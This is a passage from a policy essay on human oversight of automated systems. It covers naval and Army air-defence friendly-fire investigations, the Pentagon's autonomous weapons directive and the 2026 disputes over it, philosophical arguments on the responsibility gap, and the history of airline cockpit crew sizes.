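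The investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone, though Task & Purpose quotes "reasonable" instead of "responsible". They acknowledged that some causes were beyond the captain's control and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown, but they thought he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025 and has kept any other punishments secret. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, made an unusual admission for someone so senior, writing that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk".

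In its public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion in the group. It did not mention the faulty equipment, but naval officers discussed the faults openly with reporters. They said that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis's deficiencies. The Navy thus held the captain responsible while acknowledging the machine's faults, although the summary alone would suggest that it was blaming people to protect the machine.

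### Army trust and Navy scepticism

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot because the two systems offer similar automation but the services used it differently. The Army warned early on against Patriot's automatic mode but had made it the default by 2002, and it trained crews through rote drills. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the computer could do it. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty.

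This comparison explains much of the difference between the 2003 and 1988 shootdowns. The Patriot crews accepted a false report from their system, while the *Vincennes*'s crew trusted their own false reports over accurate data from Aegis. Each service had guarded against one of these mistakes but not the other.

On the *Gettysburg*, however, a Navy crew relied on equipment without knowing it had failed. A general habit of scepticism is little use to sailors who do not know about the particular fault.

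Distrust of a machine also doesn't necessarily make a crew cautious. The same 1991 manual advised that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Because this advice favoured firing when in doubt, a sailor could follow it, distrust the equipment and still fire at a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

The two services also face different risks. An Aegis captain who waits too long may lose the ship and hundreds of sailors. A Patriot battery can also come under attack, but it often protects people elsewhere. Some of the difference in how their crews behave may therefore come from these risks rather than from how each service taught its crews to think about automation.

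### When the victims are outsiders

The table compares the official responses to the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024.

| Case | Victims | Treatment of those responsible for firing | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 people on a civilian airliner | Investigators cleared the captain; the defense secretary had an officer's censure withdrawn | Plans for clearer displays and a correction to the "assumed enemy" guidance |
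| Patriot, 2003 | Three coalition airmen killed | Central Command cleared the Tornado's attackers; an Army board recommended a reprimand in the F/A-18 case | Air Force permission for every shot; later, new equipment and procedures |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | One jet destroyed and another narrowly missed; no deaths | The Navy relieved the captain; other punishments remain secret | More than $55 million for Aegis repairs and 15 training initiatives |

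At first glance, commanders seem to react more strongly when their own people suffer. Shooting down the airliner killed almost a hundred times as many people as the Patriot shootdowns, but it did not lead to a comparable restriction on firing. The Navy was also harsher on the captain who shot down an empty jet than on the one who killed 290 civilians.

The investigators used different standards for the two captains. In 1988 they judged Rogers by the information "available to and used by" him, while the *Gettysburg*'s captain was judged by "the totality of information available". Rogers would have fared worse under the second standard, because consoles around him showed the airliner's true altitude.

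That difference is suggestive, but nearly four decades separate the two investigations, and the Navy may have come to expect more of its captains in general. The *Gettysburg*'s captain also had more reason to expect friendly aircraft, since the jets were returning to the carrier his ship was protecting. An airliner over a gun battle was more surprising, though still foreseeable so close to an airport.

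The Patriot case only partly fits the pattern. Central Command cleared the crew who killed two British airmen, just as investigators had cleared Rogers. Perhaps allied deaths count for less than American ones, or perhaps investigators found both crews' mistakes understandable. There are so few cases that each exception can be given its own explanation.

The changes in the rules may instead reflect the level of danger. The Air Force restricted Patriot when there were few missiles left for it to stop. In 1988 the Navy still feared Iranian missiles and gunboats, and in 2024 the Houthis were still attacking its ships. The measures reported after the *Gettysburg* shootdown did not include taking away captains' authority to fire, even though the victims were American. Whether militaries restrict firing may depend on the danger they face rather than on who has died.

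Victims inside an institution also have more ways to make it respond. The airmen whom the *Gettysburg* shot down could speak to investigators and colleagues. Their accounts reached social media, and the investigators found that the aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability. The Iranian families had no such access to the US Navy. So commanders might do more for their own people not only because they care more about them, but also because those people can put pressure on them.

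Three cases cannot separate these explanations. They involve different services, weapons, enemies and decades, and they leave out the occasions when a human held fire and prevented a disaster. A better study would compare how one force responded after killing its own people with how it responded after killing outsiders, in the same war and under similar danger.

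## Military rules on human control of weapons

The changes to Patriot and Aegis each applied to one weapon and were made after something had gone wrong. The US military also has a general policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can choose their own targets. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision within 90 days. The directive's drafters had to decide which weapons deserved extra scrutiny, so the text gives some evidence of what worried them.

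### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets by itself but attacks only those an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but selecting "any tank of this model" is too broad.

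Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Neither version defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up such ambiguities. Some flexibility makes sense, since an officer who switches on a missile defence system for an hour exercises judgement even without approving each shot. But the wording is so loose that it is hard to say what would violate it.

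The procedural requirements are firmer. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the services must train the operators. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or request operator input if it can't.

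Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, as long as they target objects and not people. Patriot and Aegis fit this description when they intercept missiles automatically. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are.

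The table sets the 2023 text beside the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Must be at the crewed base or on the crewed vehicle they defend | Can be elsewhere on a network, and can defend uncrewed vehicles |
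| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Urgent-need waiver | Three senior officials request it together | Any one of four officials can request it |

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he comments on the revision line by line. He regards "sufficient confidence" as a softer requirement and describes the waiver as an escape clause from the whole approval process. But he points to stricter provisions too, including a new rule that officials must review an approved weapon again if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially.

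### What the wording suggests about motives

One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Each version uses that term about a dozen times but mentions human judgement only four or five times. The 2012 text usually pairs the term with "loss of control", sometimes to "unauthorized parties" such as hackers. The 2023 text refers instead to unauthorised people interfering with the weapon.

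Counting phrases is a crude method, because a policy about engineering will naturally repeat engineering terms. But the requirements also suggest a concern with unreliable machines, since most of them cover testing, training, clear displays and protection against tampering. Scharre likewise writes that much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they might attack the wrong target.

His commentary does not explain why the Pentagon wanted a policy in 2012. The reasons for the 2023 revision seem to have been mostly bureaucratic. In Breaking Defense (2023), Scharre said the old directive required officials to obtain a review but did not explain how. Michael Horowitz, who led the update at the Pentagon, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and noted that ten years had passed.

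The definition of an "unintended engagement" covers friendly fire, but also attacks on anyone or anything else that commanders did not mean to attack, as well as excessive collateral damage. Neither version singles out friendly forces. If friendly fire had been the drafters' main concern, they would probably have mentioned it. They would also have had good reason to scrutinise automatic missile defence, less than a decade after the Patriot shootdowns, but they exempted it.

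That exemption protects the military's own people in another way. When missiles arrive too quickly or there are too many of them, waiting for a human could kill the ship's crew. Concern for one's own side favours firing sooner here, as it did after the attack on the *Stark*.

The rules also offer some evidence of principle. An autonomous weapon that targets people can never qualify for the defensive exemption, so it needs senior approval even if it performs well in tests. The distinction could also reflect concerns about reliability, because telling a combatant from a civilian is much harder than recognising a missile.

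The 2023 version adds that reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It says this does not mean never firing, which the Air Force's 2003 restrictions on Patriot came close to requiring.

### The case from principle

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, and the more it learns for itself, the less they determine its choices. The commander who sent it could neither predict nor control whom it would attack, so blaming the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong because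 nobody can justly be held responsible for what it does. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

Critics reply that commanders already answer for weapons they cannot fully control, such as artillery. A commander who knows how often an autonomous weapon makes mistakes and uses it anyway has knowingly risked other people's lives. This reply works well for a well-tested weapon, but less well when nobody can estimate the weapon's errors or when superiors ordered the commander to use it. A military can always declare the commander responsible, but a commander who had no real control is only a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the system's failures.

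In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law already presupposes human judgement. An attack is lawful only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula settles that comparison. Asaro compares this to criminal trials, where due process depends on people who can ask whether a rule suits the case. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a responsible person has considered it and decided that it is justified.

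Another argument for human control concerns the dignity of the people targeted. If a machine selects someone to die, nobody has recognised that person as a human being whose death needs a reason. This objection does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, so better software would not answer it.

Much of conventional warfare seems to fail the same test. A gunner who shells a set of coordinates never considers the individuals there. Asaro's supporters can answer that somebody still chose the target and could have refused, whereas software makes that choice when a weapon is sent to search for people over a wide area. The argument is therefore stronger against weapons that select people than against those that intercept missiles.

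In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the targets, area, duration and circumstances of use, with human supervisors who can intervene in time. These rules would probably allow a supervised Patriot battery to shoot down missiles. Directive 3000.09 contains several similar limits, but it requires a review of weapons that the Red Cross wants banned.

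According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated internationally or banned on ethical grounds. These are arguments from principle, but most come from outside the institutions that use the weapons. They show that a military could have principled reasons for keeping humans in control, but they are not evidence that any military has such reasons.

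### Humans misidentify targets too

Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, has studied how American forces came to kill civilians in Afghanistan. One leading cause was that soldiers or aircrew mistook civilians for fighters. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Lewis argues that a human decision just before firing is a weak safeguard by itself. He would spread human judgement across the whole process, including planning, intelligence and checks for civilians nearby.

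Lewis's earlier research on a year of air strikes in Afghanistan found that drones were about ten times as likely as crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. People controlled those drones remotely and approved each strike, in no danger and with no need to rush. The finding suggests that human approval does not guarantee care, though it does not show that a machine would have done better.

A human check is particularly weak when the person and the machine rely on the same bad information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how, early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Someone who approved the strike after reading that label would have repeated the mistake. Correcting it required a person with the time and means to check the site.

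These cases weaken the claim that humans make attacks more accurate, but they do not refute Sparrow's or Asaro's arguments. Both could accept that people make terrible mistakes and still want a person to make the decision and be accountable for it.

### When keeping a human costs more

In the liability model, the cost of a human overseer was mostly wages. In war, the losses can be far greater. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that most drones need a continuous link to an operator and crash or drift off course if jamming or terrain cuts it. Under a rule requiring human approval for each attack, the military then loses the drone and cannot carry out the attack.

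The 2012 directive forbade semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to choose new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version dropped that prohibition. The practical effect may be small, because any weapon designed to choose targets when jammed would count as autonomous and would generally need senior approval. But without an explicit ban, what a weapon may do after losing contact depends on what the reviewers accept.

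The number of drones also puts pressure on human control. In Ukraine, one small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who approves the strike. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. Defenders have little time for each decision in such attacks, and CSIS expects human operators to be unable to keep up with the volume of data or the speed of future fighting.

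Uncrewed weapons also change whose lives are at stake. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. CSIS argues that it makes economic and moral sense to put robots at the front and move people back, first to remote controls and eventually from in the loop to on the loop. This also makes friendly fire less deadly, since mistakenly shooting down one's own drone kills nobody. If commanders are cautious because they fear losing their own people, we should expect human control to loosen first where mistakes endanger only machines and people outside their own forces.

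One change in the 2023 directive fits this prediction. Scharre notes that the military can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The exemption for crewed ships covers only defence against very fast or very numerous attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed vessels has no such condition. The difference may also have a more innocent explanation, since an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to supervise the weapon.

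It is unclear how far autonomy has already spread. The same CSIS analysis says that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It recommends experimenting in training now, before a war forces the decision.

### Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal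 agencies to stop using the company's products.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. By contrast, Sparrow and Asaro would want a human to decide even if the models improved.

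Anthropic also did not refuse to take part in war. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of about one every minute and a half. Many officers could have shared the approvals, so the pace alone does not show that approval was nominal, but it is a reason to ask how closely anyone checked.

Part of the difficulty is that "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the Pentagon's adoption of AI has exposed this gap. People usually picture a drone or a missile, but CSIS wants the definition to also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Otherwise the directive could require strict reviews for the drone but none for the program that selects its targets.

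### The June order and the response

On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable".

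The order also extends the pressure on suppliers. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a 90-day instruction to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Waivers can last at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises suppliers to expect the new policies to become contract requirements. A company that insists on its own limits, as Anthropic did, could therefore lose its government business.

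Commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the order. This may encourage them to be careful with autonomous weapons, but it could also mean they are blamed for decisions made above them. If the revised directive lets weapons do more on their own and superiors press units to use these weapons, commanders will be in the position Sparrow considered unfair.

A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American service members. He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after an accident abroad, so an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked about foreign civilians too, but much of the letter is about protecting American forces and power.

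Gallego made a different argument to NOTUS, that taking humans out of these decisions makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. He may believe both arguments and have chosen the one more likely to persuade a defense secretary. Arguments about friendly fire may be prominent in military policy partly because people who object for other reasons know that commanders will listen to such arguments.

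The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 provides for weapons that fire without further human input, so an official replying to critics was wrong to tell NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

### The Senate's rules and the new command

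The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and give more substance to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, stop them and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also track failures and near misses. The bill would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

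These rules would make nominal oversight harder to defend because they would require operators to have information and a way to intervene, though they would not guarantee enough time to use either. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

Hegseth then announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Under an internal memo of 30 November, the command is meant to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating it requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission statement emphasises building affordable uncrewed weapons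 quickly and "winning the cost exchange".

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The government has put the directive under heavy pressure. Because the reviews are secret, it could have changed how strictly it applies the rules without publicly changing the text.

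### Who paid for defending human control

Anthropic lost the most in these disputes: it lost government business and faced punishment by its own government. That makes its stated concern more credible than a declaration without consequences. The refusal may also have helped its reputation with customers and staff, and a supplier has reasons to avoid blame for an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people. Still, a company interested only in protecting itself could have accepted "any lawful use" and left responsibility with the military.

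The senators risked much less. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) covered Gallego's letter as a challenge to an administration of the opposing party, which is a normal part of a senator's job. It is more telling that the committee's Republican majority accepted rules drafted largely by Democrats, although it did not have to give up any weapons.

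Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, worries less about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but the Army had the same interest before 2003 and still ignored repeated warnings about Patriot.

The Pentagon's spending plans give less reason for confidence. The Senate bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. This year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, while the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons, rose from $225 million to roughly $54 billion.

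## Airline cockpits: why two pilots remain

Around 1960 some American jet airliners flew with cockpit crews of four. Today two pilots fly most airliners, with extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. As crews shrank, regulators repeatedly had to decide whether a particular crew member was still necessary, and they had unusually good accident records to help them.

The rule requiring two pilots is the most useful test of the motives for keeping humans in the cockpit. Neither the wish to have someone to blame nor the principle that a human should decide can explain the rule, because one pilot would be enough for both.

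### The flight engineer's seat

In a 1981 article in *World*, the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency's historian, Nick Komons, traced the dispute over crew size to the four-engine airliners that entered domestic service just after the Second World War. Pilots protested that the new cockpits were too complex for two people. Several fatal crashes in 1947 strengthened their case, and in 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The engineer was supposed to relieve the pilots of mechanical tasks.

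None of the crashes had happened because an engineer was missing, and most involved the DC-4, which at 73,000 pounds was too light for the rule to cover. The larger DC-6 had no engineer's station, so the engineer had to sit in a spare seat out of reach of the controls. American Airlines protested that there was "nothing whatever" for an engineer to do. The board replied that an extra pair of eyes would help. Komons thought the board wanted to "take the political heat off itself" as much as to ensure safety.

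Jets then made pilots fear for their jobs, because a Boeing 707 could do the work of five DC-6s without needing more pilots than one DC-6. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, demanded that a trained pilot occupy the engineer's seat. American Airlines had already promised the seat to its flight engineers, so to avoid a strike it agreed to carry a fourth person, who had no meaningful duties but drew full pay. Other airlines did the same. The practice ended only after nearly six years of labour disputes and a presidential commission.

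In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began setting crew sizes by workload. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but ALPA won arbitration cases that put a third pilot on the 737s of six airlines. In the second part of his FAA history, Komons writes that this pilot had no essential duties and could lose the seat whenever a government inspector came aboard. Piedmont Airlines persuaded its pilots to give up the third seat in return for higher pay and shorter hours, and Frontier did much the same. Wien, an Alaskan airline, went through a 21-month strike before its pilots agreed.

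Pilots gave up the third seat in exchange for pay, so they probably did not think it was vital to safety. They may still have thought it made flying safer. ALPA claimed only that three pilots were safer than two, never that two were unsafe, and people sometimes give up a small safety margin for money.

### The 1981 task force

The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a larger and more fuel-efficient version of an existing two-pilot jet. The FAA approved it for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage, and President Ronald Reagan responded by appointing a task force made up of a former head of the FAA, a NASA specialist and an Air Force general. The union promised to accept its verdict.

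ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted three-person crews. They argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft, share heavy workloads and take over if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers, airlines and some pilots favoured two. They thought a third person with little to do would become bored and distract the others. Both sides had money at stake, since by one estimate a third pilot cost an airline $200,000 a year per aircraft.

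McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, found that each side had chosen statistics that suited it. They did their own comparison of American passenger jets, using 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980, 74 of which involved a crew mistake. They also examined reports of near collisions from 1975 to 1980.

| Measure | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
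|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Reported near collisions per million departures | 15.09 | 25.17 |

Most of these figures favour two-person crews, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The large difference in total accidents per departure came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three. Which crew size had the lower rate of crew-related accidents depends on whether the rate is per departure or per hour. Judging by the figures, flights with two-person crews lasted a little under an hour on average and those with three-person crews nearly two. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

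Near-collision reports are ambiguous too, because pilots file them voluntarily and a third crew member may notice more near collisions. When three-person crews reported seeing the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude than three-person crews, but the task force considered these voluntary reports too unreliable to settle the question.

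It concluded unanimously that the safety records were statistically indistinguishable and that a third crew member would not make the DC-9-80 safer. It expected the same of the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Finding no difference doesn't prove there is none, but the two-person record covered more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large disadvantage would probably have shown up.

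ALPA kept its promise, and in August 1981 United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly its 737s with two pilots. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that Eastern Air Lines had agreed, under union pressure, to keep a third crew member on its new 757s. But two-person crews soon became standard on new airliners. Komons partly credited economics. The government had recently opened the airlines to competition, and a United union official admitted that the extra pilot put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position".

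The unreliability explanation fits the flight engineer's disappearance well. Better equipment took over the work, the accident record showed no harm, and the position was eliminated. Union bargaining explains why flight engineers remained so long on aircraft designed to fly without them.

### One pilot awake in cruise

Airbus and Dassault have since tried to reduce the cockpit crew again. Travel Tomorrow reports that between 2019 and 2022 both companies applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested outside the cockpit. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airbus argued that pilots could then organise their time in the cockpit better. EASA required any such arrangement to be at least as safe as the present one.

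*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents research that EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace researchers. They reviewed earlier studies, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran two simulator experiments. In the arrangement they tested, one pilot was away for up to 150 minutes. European rules already allow a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, with a colleague close enough to wake them.

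Much of what they found concerns the weaknesses of people rather than of machines:

- A pilot notices that a colleague has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation. Cameras and heart-rate monitors cannot yet match a human colleague, especially when someone is confused rather than unconscious.
- Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure barred a woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to obey once something had gone wrong.
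- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In one experiment a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned.
- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but a pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. This does not show that the arrangement is dangerous. They could not judge how well some of the new equipment would work because the manufacturers had not given them details of it. The simulator trial of woken pilots found no measurable loss of performance, though it had few participants.

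The burden of proof had also shifted since 1981, from those who wanted a third crew member to those who wanted to remove the second. The American task force found no good evidence that a third person would make flying safer, and EASA found no good evidence that flying with one pilot would be as safe as with two. If EASA had instead needed to prove that the second pilot was necessary in cruise, it might have struggled. Its caution is still reasonable, because the task force had millions of two-pilot flights to examine and there is no comparable record of airliners cruising with one pilot.

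The savings might also be small. Airlines now add one or two pilots on long flights, and the proposal aimed to reduce that number. Assuming that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, the researchers expected new costs for equipment and training with little benefit.

### Decisions since the study

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. It has turned to "smart cockpits", which have better equipment to support pilots. In September 2026 it was working on requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It does not appear to have approved flying with one pilot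 during cruise.

Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on the idea, while Lufthansa had also worked on it but had no plans to use it. AviTrader reported that Andrea Boiardi, an EASA manager, thought only the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, would be suitable.

Pilots' unions oppose flying with fewer than two pilots on the flight deck. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the United Nations' aviation agency that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot. The American union ALPA warned its members in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure to reduce crews had not ended. Pilots also point to the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

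For about 40 years, the FAA let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although these small jets require two pilots. It ended these exemptions in September 2026. The change affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. The agency had found "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions, Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. According to a summary published with that article, the accident rate was twice as high with one pilot as with two, but the comparison may also reflect differences in who flies alone and where.

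These are mostly private and business jets, and the FAA still allows a single pilot on small jets designed for one. The agency's decision was about whether pilots had the skill to fly safely alone. That fits the unreliability explanation, though here the human is the unreliable part.

### What a pilot does for an airline's liability

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs what airlines owe passengers hurt or killed in accidents on most international flights. An airline must pay proven losses up to a limit even if it was not at fault. The limit is currently 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies, or roughly $200,000. The airline can avoid liability for losses above the limit by proving that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame.

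Having a pilot does little to protect the airline from liability under these rules. The airline pays up to the limit whether or not the pilot made a mistake, and above the limit a pilot's mistake, like any other employee's, can defeat the airline's defence. Suppose faulty software causes a crash and one passenger's family loses $2 million. If the pilots could have done nothing about it, the airline may be able to blame the manufacturer and pay only about $200,000. If the pilots reacted badly and made the crash worse, the airline owes the full $2 million, though it can try to recover some of it from the manufacturer. In the earlier liability model, this means the airline's share of the loss can be larger with a pilot than without one.

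An airline therefore has a financial reason to want pilots who prevent crashes, but almost none to want pilots who merely take the blame. (Flying without pilots wouldn't necessarily save money, since a court might consider that negligent in itself.) American courts applied similar reasoning long before the Convention. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an army aircraft on autopilot had hit a small plane. The judge held that the army pilot still had a duty to keep a lookout, so the government, as the pilot's employer, was liable.

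Unlike the airline, the manufacturer does not employ the pilots and is not covered by the Convention, so families can sue it separately for a defective design. It can then argue for paying less if the pilots made a mistake. If the second pilot were there to take the blame, we would expect manufacturers to defend that seat most strongly, but Airbus and Dassault asked for permission to leave it empty for part of the flight. They may have reasoned that one pilot could take the blame just as well as two, but then blame cannot explain why regulators insist on two.

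### When blaming the pilots works

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang trace how American aviation has assigned responsibility since the first autopilots. They find that control gradually moved to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone is based on this pattern.

One of her examples was Air France 447, whose pilots stalled the aircraft after its airspeed sensors iced over. Avery adds, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, that the sensor problem was already known and that Air France was replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Even so, the public and the official report focused on the pilots.

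Avery tested this reaction in experiments about a car crash and a racially biased bail decision. When a machine handed control to a person just before the harm, participants put most of the fault on the person, even if that person had little chance of doing better. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. Explaining the difficulties of handovers seemed to somewhat reduce the bias against the person who took over from a machine.

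Airbus and Air France both stood trial for manslaughter in France, even though the dead pilots had been blamed for the crash. A court acquitted the companies in 2023, but prosecutors appealed, and the companies stood trial again in 2025, sixteen years after the crash.

Boeing had less success in directing attention to pilots after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when the measured angle of flight was too steep. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor triggered it, and it kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would recognise its effects within seconds and follow an existing procedure for a similar fault.

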